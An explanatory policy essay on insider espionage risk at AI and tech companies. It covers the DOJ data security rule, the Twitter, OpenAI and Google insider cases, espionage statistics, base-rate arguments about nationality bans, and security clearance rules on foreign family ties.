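The Justice Department's data security rule, 28 CFR Part 202, turns the same idea into a detailed legal test. It took effect in April 2025 and limits the access that "countries of concern", including China, Russia and Iran, can get to Americans' sensitive personal data through companies and individuals defined as "covered persons".

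A foreign individual is a covered person if they live mainly in a country of concern, or if they work for its government or for a covered company. Covered companies include those based in a country of concern, organized under its law, or at least half owned by such a state or by other covered persons. An American firm's Chinese subsidiary is therefore covered. The Attorney General can also designate anyone in the world who acts for a country of concern or is under its control.

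A Chinese citizen living in the United States is not a covered person unless the Attorney General designates her individually. Under the rule, anyone in the United States is a US person, whatever passport or visa they hold, and so are US citizens and green card holders living abroad. The table shows whether several people are covered persons under the rule and whether Chinese officers could detain them or stop them from leaving China.

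| Person | Covered person? | Could Chinese officers hold them now? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen living in California on a work visa | No | No |
| The same person, visiting her parents in Chengdu for two weeks | No | Yes |
| Chinese citizen living in Chengdu and working for a US company | Yes | Yes |
| French citizen living in Shanghai and working for a US company | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese citizen living in Toronto and working for a Shenzhen company | Yes | No |
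| US citizen living in Shanghai | No, unless designated | Yes |

An American company may still employ a covered person. But if the job would involve access to government-related data or to large amounts of sensitive personal data, the company must first meet security requirements set by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It can deny the employee access to the data altogether, or use methods such as masking and encryption so that the employee can't link the data to identifiable people. It must also keep a written compliance program and have it audited.

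A dataset counts as large if it contains the genomes of more than 100 Americans, the health or financial records of more than 10,000, or identifiers, such as device numbers linked to names, for more than 100,000. Jin would have been a covered person, and direct access to Zoom's whole American customer database might well have fallen under the rule. The handful of dissidents' records that his colleagues looked up for him would have been far below the threshold.

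Model weights are outside the rule as well, because its definition of sensitive personal data excludes trade secrets and other data that does not relate to an individual. The rule's closest example is a chatbot that can reproduce the health records in its training data. Selling a covered person access to that chatbot can count as selling the records. A lab could therefore break the rule by letting an engineer in Beijing browse its users' medical conversations, but letting him download its best model would not by itself break it.

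### What location tells a lab, and what it misses

A lab could still borrow the test for its own access decisions. Where someone lives and works is a better guide than their passport to whether a state can enforce an order against them. Judging by location is also fairer, because people can move but cannot change where they were born. A location rule would restrict a French engineer in Shanghai as much as a Chinese one, and would not restrict a Chinese engineer in California. The rule would still burden staff who have done nothing wrong. Zoom employed hundreds of people in China, mostly in research and development, and its restrictions applied to colleagues of Jin whom nobody had accused of anything.

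Even a lab with no office in China needs to know where its staff are working as well as where they live, because an engineer who lives in California could log in from her parents' flat in Chengdu.

Even with perfect location data, a rule based on location would miss people who are pressured through relatives abroad. The Zoom case includes examples of this pressure. According to the Justice Department, a critic of the Communist Party living in Australia received a call from their father in China in April 2020. A police officer who was with the father told the critic to stop their political activities, hand over their social media passwords and come home. The critic refused, and described the call at the Zoom commemoration on May 31. The next day the police sent the parents a screenshot of their child in the meeting, and the father wrote to ask whether the critic wanted their parents "dead".

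## The Saudi cases at Twitter and OpenAI

Ahmad Abouammo, Ali Alzabarah and Abdulrahman Alfozan all lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and worked for American technology companies, so a rule based on where staff live would have restricted none of them. US prosecutors accused Abouammo and Alzabarah of looking up Twitter users' private data for Saudi Arabia in 2014 and 2015. Abouammo is the only one of the three who has stood trial. Prosecutors accuse Alfozan of bugging a conference room at OpenAI in 2026, but they have not charged him with doing it on anyone's behalf.

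### How a Saudi official reached two Twitter employees

Abouammo, a US citizen, managed Twitter's partnerships with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. His job included dealing with Saudi officials, among them Bader Al Asaker, a close aide of Mohammed bin Salman, who is now crown prince. Al Asaker gave Abouammo a Hublot watch worth about $20,000 when they met in London in December 2014. Abouammo later advertised it on Craigslist for roughly twice that.

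Within days of the meeting, Abouammo began looking up the email address and phone number behind @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused members of the royal family of corruption. *SCOTUS* (2026), the federal defenders' summary of his case, reports that he received $300,000. The first payments went to a bank account in Lebanon in his father's name. He left Twitter in May 2015, moved to Seattle and started a social media business.

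Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, was an engineer who helped keep Twitter's service running. According to the FBI's 2019 complaint, the head of a Saudi marketing company arranged for him to meet Al Asaker in Washington in May 2015. About a week later he allegedly started opening user accounts in bulk, viewing more than 6,000 in six months, including at least 33 that Saudi police had asked Twitter about. He could see users' email addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth and login IP addresses. His job gave him no reason to find out who was behind a dissident's account, but Twitter's internal tools let him do so.

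It is less clear what Alzabarah got in return. Prosecutors point to the job he later took at a foundation belonging to bin Salman.

The harm to users is also hard to trace. In 2018, Saudi authorities arrested Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, a Red Crescent worker in Riyadh who ran an anonymous satirical account, and a court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. His sister, who lives in California, believes the Twitter breach exposed him, but no court has established that it did.

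Twitter's managers confronted Alzabarah on December 2, 2015. He admitted looking at user data and said he had done it out of curiosity. They took his laptop, put him on leave and had him escorted out of the building. The next day he flew to Saudi Arabia with his wife and daughter and emailed his resignation on the way. He has not returned to face the charges.

### Abouammo's conviction and appeals

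Abouammo's lawyers argued at trial that he had been doing his ordinary job, that expensive gifts were customary in Saudi business, and that prosecutors were blaming him because they had let Alzabarah escape. In August 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted him on six counts, including acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, fraud and money laundering. It acquitted him on five other fraud counts. Judge Edward Chen sentenced him to three and a half years in prison that December.

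The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in *United States v. Abouammo* (2024), but the Supreme Court then reviewed one of them. In 2018, FBI agents had visited Abouammo at his home in Seattle to ask about the payments, and he gave them a fake invoice for consulting work. Prosecutors tried him in California, where the investigation was based, for falsifying that document. In *Abouammo v. United States*, Kagan (2026) wrote for a unanimous Court that this was the wrong place. Prosecutors had to bring the charge in Seattle, where he made the invoice (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight*, 2026).

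The Court issued that ruling on June 11, 2026, and sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit. It did not consider whether Abouammo had worked for the Saudis, so the jury's finding that he acted as a foreign agent still stands.

### The recorder behind the television

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, studied at MIT and Berkeley and has lived in the United States for 15 years. He has been a lawful permanent resident since 2020, and his interview for US citizenship was due in November 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026). He joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025, after the company had tightened its vetting of staff.

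The FBI arrested Alfozan on October 9, 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the complaint. On September 30, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind the television in a conference room where executives discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. It was plugged into one of the television's USB ports and hidden in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. The company concluded that it had been there since about September 28. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he was not authorized to use it.

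According to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, investigators also say that Alfozan used his wife's AI chatbot account to work out how to build a recorder that could run continuously, encrypt its recordings and let someone listen live. OpenAI told prosecutors it had evidence that he planned to hide more devices around the office.

Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. In a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), they said dozens were recordings of conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many of which may involve trade secrets. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) adds that representatives of a foreign government took part in at least one recorded meeting, and that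 Alfozan had AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, sorted by date and content.

The dates in these accounts are not fully consistent. If the recorder was placed on September 28, the recordings from earlier in the month must come from an earlier placement or another device. Focal News says camera footage shows Alfozan planting the device on October 5, but OpenAI had already found this recorder by then. The Jerusalem Post says the image from that day shows him looking behind the television.

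### What he is charged with, and what he isn't

Alfozan is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept other people's conversations, a crime that carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors can prove it without showing who the recordings were for. A conviction would therefore not settle whether Alfozan worked for Saudi Arabia, whereas Abouammo's jury had to decide whether Abouammo did.

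Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) notes that the complaint does not allege spying. It also quotes an October filing in which prosecutors wrote that Alfozan might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was less careful when the Justice Department announced the arrest, promising to protect American intellectual property "from foreign threats".

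Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and the law presumes him innocent. In November his lawyers said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrongly treating the investigation as finished.

### The prince, the ministry and the plane tickets

Prosecutors rely mainly on Alfozan's messages to link him to Saudi Arabia. They say that throughout 2025 and 2026 he was in frequent contact on WhatsApp with an unnamed member of the royal family, who wanted him to come home and work on a new AI venture. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which relays a WIRED report, quotes one message from May 2026: "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!" Alfozan allegedly answered "100", which prosecutors take as agreement.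 He told the royal that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. Prosecutors also say he was in touch with representatives of the Saudi communications ministry.

Alfozan was also a venture partner at a Saudi investment firm that lists a prince among its partners. CNBC reported this but did not say that the prince had done anything wrong or that he was the royal in the messages.

Several press accounts treat two sets of plane tickets as one. Alfozan himself bought the first set, which were one-way tickets to Riyadh via Istanbul. The flight was scheduled for October 12, three days after the FBI arrested him. His lawyers say the family planned to spend about two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia after the birth of their son, and that he bought the tickets more than two weeks before the recorder was allegedly planted. That timing helps him less if, as prosecutors claim, he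 was already making recordings earlier in September. After the arrest, prosecutors say, a Saudi military official paid for new one-way tickets, and Alfozan's wife and son left the next day.

### Detention, bond and the motion to revoke it

At a hearing on October 19, Alfozan's lawyers offered about $1 million, almost everything he owned, as security for his release. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay his entire bond. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse asked whether the consulate would still pay if he set the bond at $10 million, and said the offer looked like a "blank check". A bond works only if the defendant would lose something by fleeing. Tse doubted that Alfozan would lose anything if Riyadh could repay him, and ordered him held.

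Tse changed his mind on November 24, saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." He set bond at $1 million, with Alfozan to pay half and three long-standing friends guaranteeing the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), adds that Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay at his home in Millbrae, south of San Francisco. Tse was deciding whether Alfozan would return for trial, so his remark describes the evidence prosecutors had so far and does not clear Alfozan.

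The next day, prosecutors moved to revoke the release. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) quotes their argument that Alfozan has as little reason to stay as he did when Tse first detained him. His lawyer says Alfozan has followed every condition and won't flee. A judge was due to hear the motion on December 3, 2026, and jury selection is scheduled for January 20, 2027.

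The consulate's offer is much better evidence that Alfozan could flee than that he was a Saudi agent. Saudi Arabia has paid bail for citizens accused of crimes unrelated to espionage. In 2016 its consulate put up $100,000 for a student in Oregon who had hit and killed a teenager with his car. He disappeared shortly before his trial and turned out to be back in Saudi Arabia.

### An order, or only an offer

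No public evidence shows a legal order in any of the three cases. Saudi Arabia's Basic Law, which serves as its constitution, makes defending the homeland a duty of every citizen. But prosecutors have not described any official citing that duty, or any statute, to Alzabarah or Alfozan. Abouammo was not a Saudi citizen and had no such duty.

Prosecutors have also not described threats against the men's relatives, though Saudi Arabia does use that method. In 2020 it detained two adult children of Saad Aljabri, a former intelligence official who had fled to Canada. A defendant who had received such a threat would have good reason to say so, because it could reduce his sentence. Abouammo's lawyers instead told the jury that he had done nothing wrong. Alzabarah has never answered the charges in court, so in his case the lack of any reported threat is weaker evidence that there was none.

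Money clearly explains Abouammo's conduct. Inducement is also the most likely explanation for Alzabarah's conduct, given the meeting with Al Asaker and the job that followed, although he may have felt loyal to his country too.

Alfozan's motive is still uncertain. A Saudi royal apparently wanted to hire him, but governments and companies routinely recruit AI engineers, and a job offer is not evidence that anyone asked him to bug a room. "100" could express patriotism, or it could be a polite reply to a well-connected man who might invest in his next company. If Alfozan made the recordings at all, he may have made them for himself rather than for a foreign official, since someone planning to start or join an AI venture could profit from knowing OpenAI's plans.

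Saudi officials would still have had the means to threaten him. Prosecutors say he has at least two bank accounts in Saudi Arabia, and his wife, who holds a US visitor visa, went back there with their son. But in the evidence so far, the officials offered him help.

### What each employer could have noticed

Twitter had the evidence against Alzabarah in its own records. If the complaint is right, he was an engineer whose job didn't require personal data, yet he opened thousands of users' accounts. A simple count of lookups per employee would have flagged him within days. Abouammo would have been much harder to spot, because he looked up only a few accounts and his job gave him plausible reasons to help prominent users with theirs. He didn't tell Twitter about the watch and the payments, which would have exposed him.

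At OpenAI, the most useful warning might have been Alfozan's position at the Saudi investment firm. It is unclear whether he held it throughout his time at OpenAI or told the company about it. Holders of US security clearances have to report many foreign contacts, but an engineer at a private lab has no such duty unless his employer creates one. OpenAI could reasonably ask all its staff to declare outside positions and paid work for foreign governments. Asking them to declare job offers is more delicate, because few people want their employer to know they are thinking of leaving. An employer would not normally see private WhatsApp messages.

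Cameras recorded Alfozan on several dates near the executive conference room, which he had no authority to use. This was another clue, but walking past a room in an office is hardly suspicious. A lock that opened only for people with a meeting there would have worked better than having someone watch the footage.

The table shows which rules would have stopped each man, assuming that the allegations against Alzabarah and Alfozan are true.

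| Rule | Abouammo | Alzabarah | Alfozan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude Saudi citizens | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exclude citizens of China, Russia and Iran | No | No | No |
| Exclude staff who live in Saudi Arabia | No | No | No |
| Require everyone to declare foreign gifts and outside posts | Only if he answered honestly | Probably not | Possibly |
| Limit data and rooms to what each job requires | Partly | Yes | Yes, for the conference room |

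A ban on Saudi citizens does best among the nationality rules, but few employers would have considered one, because Saudi Arabia is a US security partner and isn't among the "countries of concern" in the Justice Department's data security rule. The ban would also have missed Abouammo, the only one of the three whom a jury has convicted. If Alfozan had become a US citizen in time, even a ban on all foreign citizens would have missed him too, although naturalization by itself would not have changed his bank accounts, his contacts or the royal's interest in him.

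An employer also can't estimate from these cases how likely a Saudi engineer is to spy. That would require knowing how many Saudis have worked at companies like Twitter and OpenAI without spying, and nobody has published that number.

The companies' timing also mattered. Twitter confronted Alzabarah before anyone was ready to arrest him, and he boarded a plane the next day. The FBI arrested Alfozan nine days after OpenAI found the recorder and three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh.

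## The Google engineer convicted of taking AI secrets, and what espionage records show

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, had a one-way ticket from San Francisco to Beijing for January 7, 2024. FBI agents searched his home the day before the flight and took his passport. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of stealing Google's AI secrets and of economic espionage. The Justice Department called the espionage verdict the first such conviction involving AI, but the judge threw out the economic espionage part of the verdict seven months later.

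### What Ding took, and for whom

Ding, a Chinese citizen, moved to California at 23 and worked for two chip-design companies before he joined Google in 2019. He wrote software that helps thousands of chips work together to train an AI model. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Prosecutors later counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, and argued that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

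Ding took documents describing the design of Google's own AI chips, the machines built around them, a custom network card, and the software that runs all of it, but no model weights. Google had limited this material to staff who needed it for their work. That kind of limit would have stopped Ali Alzabarah at Twitter, but it did not stop Ding because he was one of those staff.

The Wire China's account of the trial traces his plans to 2020, when he began exchanging messages with a recruiter in China. The recruiter put him in touch with six companies, with little success. In spring 2022 he spoke by video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing startup, and he made the first upload that same month. In June, Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock.

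Ding spent the following winter in China, where he helped Rongshu look for investors. By the end of May 2023 he was running his own startup, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. Prosecutors said he listed a Google vice president he had never met as a reference in order to get into a Beijing startup program, and set up a fake email account in the man's name. That November he told investors in Beijing that Zhisuan could replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. He never told Google about either company.

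### What Google missed

Google's security staff testified that their systems log about three trillion data points on employees' activity every day, and that the software tracking uploads and downloads records six million events. But Ding copied the documents in a way that removed the labels this software relied on, so Google did not notice a year of his uploads.

Google also had an alert for employees whose badge and laptop appeared to be in different places. On three days in December 2023, while Ding was in China, he had his intern scan his badge at the office. According to The Wire China, Google failed to flag the mismatch. The intern testified that Ding hadn't told her he was raising money for a startup, and that staff often swiped badges for one another after Google began requiring them to come in.

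The best chance to stop Ding came that same week, when Google noticed a new batch of uploads and an investigator questioned him by video. Ding said he had no other job and wasn't looking for one. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. Google didn't search his network history until three weeks later, when it found the earlier uploads.

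Google ran that search because an outsider had told the company about Ding's presentation in Beijing. The startup program had published his biography, including his claims about Google, the day after the event. For more than a month, anyone who read Chinese technology news could have found information that Google had missed. Google referred the case to the FBI on January 5, two days before Ding's flight.

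### Why the judge threw out the espionage convictions

Prosecutors charged Ding with theft of trade secrets and economic espionage for each of seven categories of documents. To prove theft of trade secrets, they had to show that he meant to benefit someone other than Google. To prove economic espionage, they also had to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent working for one. District Judge Vince Chhabria ruled before the trial that the foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. Ding could therefore have been guilty of economic espionage without ever speaking to a Chinese official.

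The jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. In June 2026 Judge Chhabria upheld the seven theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). On August 20 the judge acquitted him of the seven espionage counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

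The decision depended largely on dates. Prosecutors based their case on uploads that ended in spring 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. At a hearing covered in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what Ding did months later. He wrote in the ruling that even the autumn evidence suggested only an intent to "make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

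On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had lost nothing. He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network.

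Another engineer, Anthony Levandowski, received a longer sentence for stealing Google's trade secrets as he left for an American company, Uber. He had worked on self-driving cars and was sentenced to 18 months (Rosenblatt, 2020, *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*). President Trump pardoned him five months later.

### Ambition without an order

Prosecutors did not allege that anyone ordered or threatened Ding, and no order or threat appears in The Wire China's account of the trial. He sent the recruiter his résumé and kept trying after several companies turned him down. Rongshu's chairman did ask him to brief colleagues on Google's internal document library, but Ding put the briefing off until he was back in China. He said the documents were confidential, but that what a person knew was not confidential once they had left the job.

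Chinese state incentives played a part, though mostly after the uploads. In November 2023, Ding reported that a state-owned company in Shanghai was willing to invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan if the head of the startup program also took part. He also applied to a Shanghai talent program, one of many that offer money and other support to people who bring expertise back to China, and promised to help the country build world-class computing infrastructure. These offers help explain why a startup in China looked promising, but they cannot explain why he started copying files 18 months earlier. The incentives could influence him without the officials who designed them knowing about him.

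On paper he was more exposed than many of his colleagues, though he stole the files before that exposure could matter. China's National Intelligence Law applied to him as a citizen, and he had spent five months within reach of the Chinese police. Honest answers about travel and outside jobs would have marked him as a risk, but he lied to the investigator who did ask. His exposure was also growing, because a founder who depends on state-owned investors and customers cannot easily refuse an official's request.

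Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric's power business, did something similar. While he was taking files about GE's turbines, he started companies in China and sought money from government bodies there, according to Midpage's *United States v. Zheng* (2024), a summary of his appeal. A jury convicted him of conspiring to commit economic espionage, and the Second Circuit (2024) upheld the conviction. He was born in China but had become a US citizen, so a ban on foreign citizens would not have applied to him.

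### What the spy counts measure

The broadest attempt to count spies by birthplace is *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021) by Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors immigration. Nowrasteh identified 1,485 people who had spied on governments or companies in the United States between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 were foreign-born, 583 were native-born, and 12 had birthplaces he could not establish. He estimated that a foreign-born person had a 1 in 2.2 million chance per year of being identified as a spy, about six times the 1 in 13.1 million chance for a native-born person.

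That ratio is evidence that birthplace and espionage are related, and it comes from an author with no obvious wish to find it. But a lab can learn little from it about its own staff. At Nowrasteh's rate, a company with 1,000 foreign-born employees would expect one identified spy every 2,200 years. That estimate is implausibly low because he divided by the whole population, and most people have no secrets worth stealing. The study also covers "espionage-related" crimes other than spying. People born in Mexico are among its five largest foreign-born groups, probably because of arms smuggling, which has little in common with copying a company's research.

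Katherine Herbig's studies for PERSEREC, a Pentagon research center on personnel security, are more useful on motive. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses, and compares them by the period when they began. Herbig used published sources to record each person's background, job, clearance and apparent motives. Coercion was rare among them, and money, divided loyalties and resentment of an employer were all much more common.

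In an earlier edition, published in 2008, Herbig found that two-thirds of the Americans who had started spying since 1990 had volunteered. This post-1990 group was more likely than earlier spies to be naturalized citizens and to have ties abroad, though 65 percent were native-born.

Irvin Scarbeck, an American diplomat in Warsaw, is one of the better-documented examples of coercion. Polish agents photographed him with his Polish lover around 1960 and threatened to imprison her unless he gave them documents. They had no legal hold over him, but could pressure him through someone within their reach.

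Herbig's low figure for coercion probably understates the risk at a lab. She studied American citizens, many of whom had security clearances, and the government often refuses clearances to people whose close relatives live under a hostile state. The people easiest to coerce were therefore less likely to get access to secrets. A lab that hires engineers from around the world without such screening probably employs more of them. Her dataset of spies also leaves out people who reported a threat instead of giving in.

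### Cases the counts leave out

Both studies could include only people who had been caught. Victor Manuel Rocha, a former US ambassador to Bolivia, secretly worked for Cuba for about four decades before his arrest in December 2023, which came too late for him to be included in either study. Rocha was born in Colombia, so sorting spies by birthplace would also link him to the wrong country.

Newer figures mostly concern China. In a 2023 update to its survey, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, listed 224 reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. The list can show what China's agents want, but because it covers only one country, it can't show whether people from China spy more than others. In 2020, Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that almost half of the bureau's nearly 5,000 active counterintelligence cases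 related to China, a share that reflects where the FBI was looking as well as what it had found.

Data on espionage cases depend partly on where investigators look. The legal scholar Andrew Kim examined a sample of prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act from 1997 to 2015 and inferred defendants' ethnicity from their names. About one in five defendants of Asian heritage were never proved guilty of espionage or another serious crime, roughly twice the rate for defendants with Western names. This suggests that prosecutors charged Asian defendants on weaker evidence, although names are a crude guide to ethnicity and a failed prosecution doesn't prove innocence.

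Some of the best-known corporate cases failed too. A judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned chipmaker charged under the Justice Department's former China Initiative, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage*. In 2026 the department dropped its case against Pangang, another Chinese state-owned company, mid-trial, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. A dataset that counts charges would include both cases.

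Chhabria had a similar worry about Ding's case. In April 2025 he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the case go to trial and later upheld the theft convictions. Those convictions don't rule out the possibility that Ding is in the records partly because prosecutors were more interested in people like him.

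### What a higher rate means for one lab

Even a large difference between groups may be a poor reason to exclude one of them. In an invented example, a lab has 5,000 employees, and 1,000 of them are citizens of state X. Two of those 1,000 are spies, and so is one of the other 4,000.

The rate is 0.2 percent in the first group and 0.025 percent in the second, so a citizen of state X is eight times as likely to be a spy. If the lab bars every citizen of state X, it removes two spies and 998 innocent people, and leaves the third spy at work. The table shows how the result changes with different invented numbers.

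| Scenario | Staff from X | Spies among them | Spies among the rest | Innocent people barred | Spies missed | Innocent people barred per spy removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 998 | 1 of 3 | 499 |
| One more spy elsewhere, so far undetected | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 998 | 2 of 4 | 499 |
| State X has 20 spies in the lab | 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 980 | 1 of 21 | 49 |
| State X has 200 spies in the lab | 1,000 | 200 | 1 | 800 | 1 of 201 | 4 |
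| The lab has few staff from X | 20 | 2 | 1 | 18 | 1 of 3 | 9 |

The case for a ban is much stronger if a state has placed or recruited a large share of its citizens at the lab, or if few innocent people belong to the group. No public evidence suggests that any state has recruited a fifth of its citizens at an American AI company. With numbers this small, one undetected spy among the other 4,000 would cut the ratio from eight to four, and a security team that watched only citizens of state X would be unlikely to find that person.

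A ban could still be worthwhile, because a single theft could be extremely expensive. If barring each innocent employee costs the lab $1 million in lost work, the ban in the starting example would pay for itself as long as each spy would otherwise do more than $499 million of damage. This ignores the harm to the employees themselves. The theft of a leading model's weights could plausibly cost that much, so someone could understand the statistics and still favor a ban.

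The ban looks much less worthwhile once the lab has other defenses. Suppose each of the three spies would attempt one theft, and the lab adopts a control that stops 90 percent of attempts, whoever makes them. The control would prevent 2.7 thefts on average without barring anyone, while the ban alone would prevent two. Adding the ban to the control would prevent only another 0.2 thefts, which would justify its cost only if each theft did about $5 billion of damage. If the control stopped fewer than two-thirds of attempts, however, the ban would prevent more thefts than the control.

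## How US clearance adjudicators weigh foreign ties

The US government decides case by case which Americans can have access to classified information, and it asks every applicant about relatives abroad. If officials object to an applicant's family ties, the dispute can end in a published ruling that withholds names but gives the facts and reasons. In July 2026, a judge ruled in the case of an engineer who calls or texts his retired parents in China every week. Apart from his US citizenship, his position is much like that of the engineer in California.

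### From questionnaire to appeal

An employee of a defense contractor needs her employer to sponsor her clearance application. She fills in a questionnaire that covers her relatives, foreign contacts, property and travel. Investigators check her answers against records and interview her and people who know her. If the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency is satisfied, it grants the clearance without a hearing before a judge.

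If it isn't, officials send her a statement of reasons, which lists the facts that worry them. She admits or denies each one and can ask for a hearing. An administrative judge from the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals then decides the case under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), which sets the procedure for contractors' staff. Either side can appeal to the office's Appeal Board, which checks whether the judge got the facts or the law wrong, overlooked something important or failed to explain the result. The board doesn't hear the evidence again.

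The engineer applied in December 2024, received his statement of reasons in October 2025, replied in January 2026 and had a video hearing in May. The judge denied him a clearance on July 2, more than 18 months after he applied (Harvey 2026, *ISCR Case No. 25-01093*).

Even a weak concern can take most of a year to resolve. *ISCR Case No. 25-00181* (Hale, 2026) involved a 29-year-old man who had made foreign friends as a minor while traveling with his British mother and had not been in direct contact with them for over ten years. He got his clearance 11 months after the statement of reasons, and by then the government's lawyer had no objection.

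### Guideline B and "heightened risk"

Adjudicators apply the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD 4, which the director of national intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent. Its 13 guidelines cover matters such as debt, drug use and crime. Guideline B covers foreign influence.

Under Guideline B, foreign contacts and interests are a concern if they divide a person's allegiance, or if someone could use them to manipulate, induce, pressure or coerce that person. The concern covers money and loyalty as well as threats against relatives, whether or not a foreign law obliges the person to help. Harvey wrote pages about Chinese espionage in the ruling but never mentioned China's National Intelligence Law, which no longer bound the engineer because he had given up his Chinese citizenship.

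Nine kinds of fact can count against an applicant. Three of them matter only if they create a "heightened risk" of foreign influence:

- contact with a relative, friend or associate who lives abroad or is a foreign citizen
- a home shared with another person, whatever that person's citizenship
- substantial property, financial or business interests abroad

The other six are ties that create a conflict between her duty to protect information and her wish to help someone foreign, failure to report a foreign association, unauthorized dealings with a suspected intelligence agent, conduct that leaves her open to foreign pressure, signs that foreigners are trying to make her more vulnerable, and counterintelligence information indicating that her access may be too risky.

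Heightened risk means more risk than comes with simply having a relative who lives under a foreign government. Foreman (2025), in *ISCR Case No. 23-02826*, calls this "a relatively low standard". The government needs only "substantial evidence" of the facts, which can be less than is needed to show that they are more likely true than not. The applicant must then prove that the concern is mitigated.

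She can do so in six ways, and most disputes are about the first three. She can show that her relatives' situation, including the country they live in, makes it unlikely that she will have to choose between them and the United States. She can show that she would choose the United States if she had to, because her foreign ties are slight or her American ones are deep and long-standing. Or she can show that her contact with foreigners is casual and infrequent. The other three are that the contacts were official business, that she promptly reported any approach or threat as her agency required, or that her foreign property is too minor to serve as leverage.

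The judge must then weigh everything known about her, good and bad, which SEAD 4 calls the whole-person concept. Most of the nine factors it lists are about conduct, such as how recent it was, what motivated it and whether the person has reformed. These suit an applicant who once used drugs much better than one whose mother lives in Chengdu. Only one factor, "the potential for pressure, coercion, exploitation, or duress", clearly fits her case. An adjudicator who finds a serious concern may still recommend approval with an exception if specific safeguards can manage the risk.

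Under Guideline A, which covers allegiance, adjudicators consider whether a person has supported espionage, sabotage or the violent overthrow of the US government. According to the guideline, "there is no positive test for allegiance". Guideline C covers acts that suggest a preference for another country, such as seeking a post in its government or hiding possession of its passport. Dual citizenship alone does not disqualify anyone.

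### Non-citizens and the 1995 executive order

SEAD 4 rests partly on Executive Order 12968, signed in 1995. Both forbid the government to discriminate by national origin when it decides who may see classified information. The order also restricts clearances to US citizens. The government therefore can't refuse an American a clearance because she was born in Shanghai, but it must refuse one to a green card holder.

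An agency with compelling reasons can give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access to classified information for a particular project. Investigators must be able to check the last ten years of the person's life, and the person may see nothing more secret than the government would release to their own country, which for a Chinese citizen is almost nothing. Adjudicators weigh individual circumstances only for US citizens, so all the rulings on family ties are about citizens. A lab that wants to assess engineers on work visas will find no rulings about non-citizens like them.

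### Two rulings on family in China

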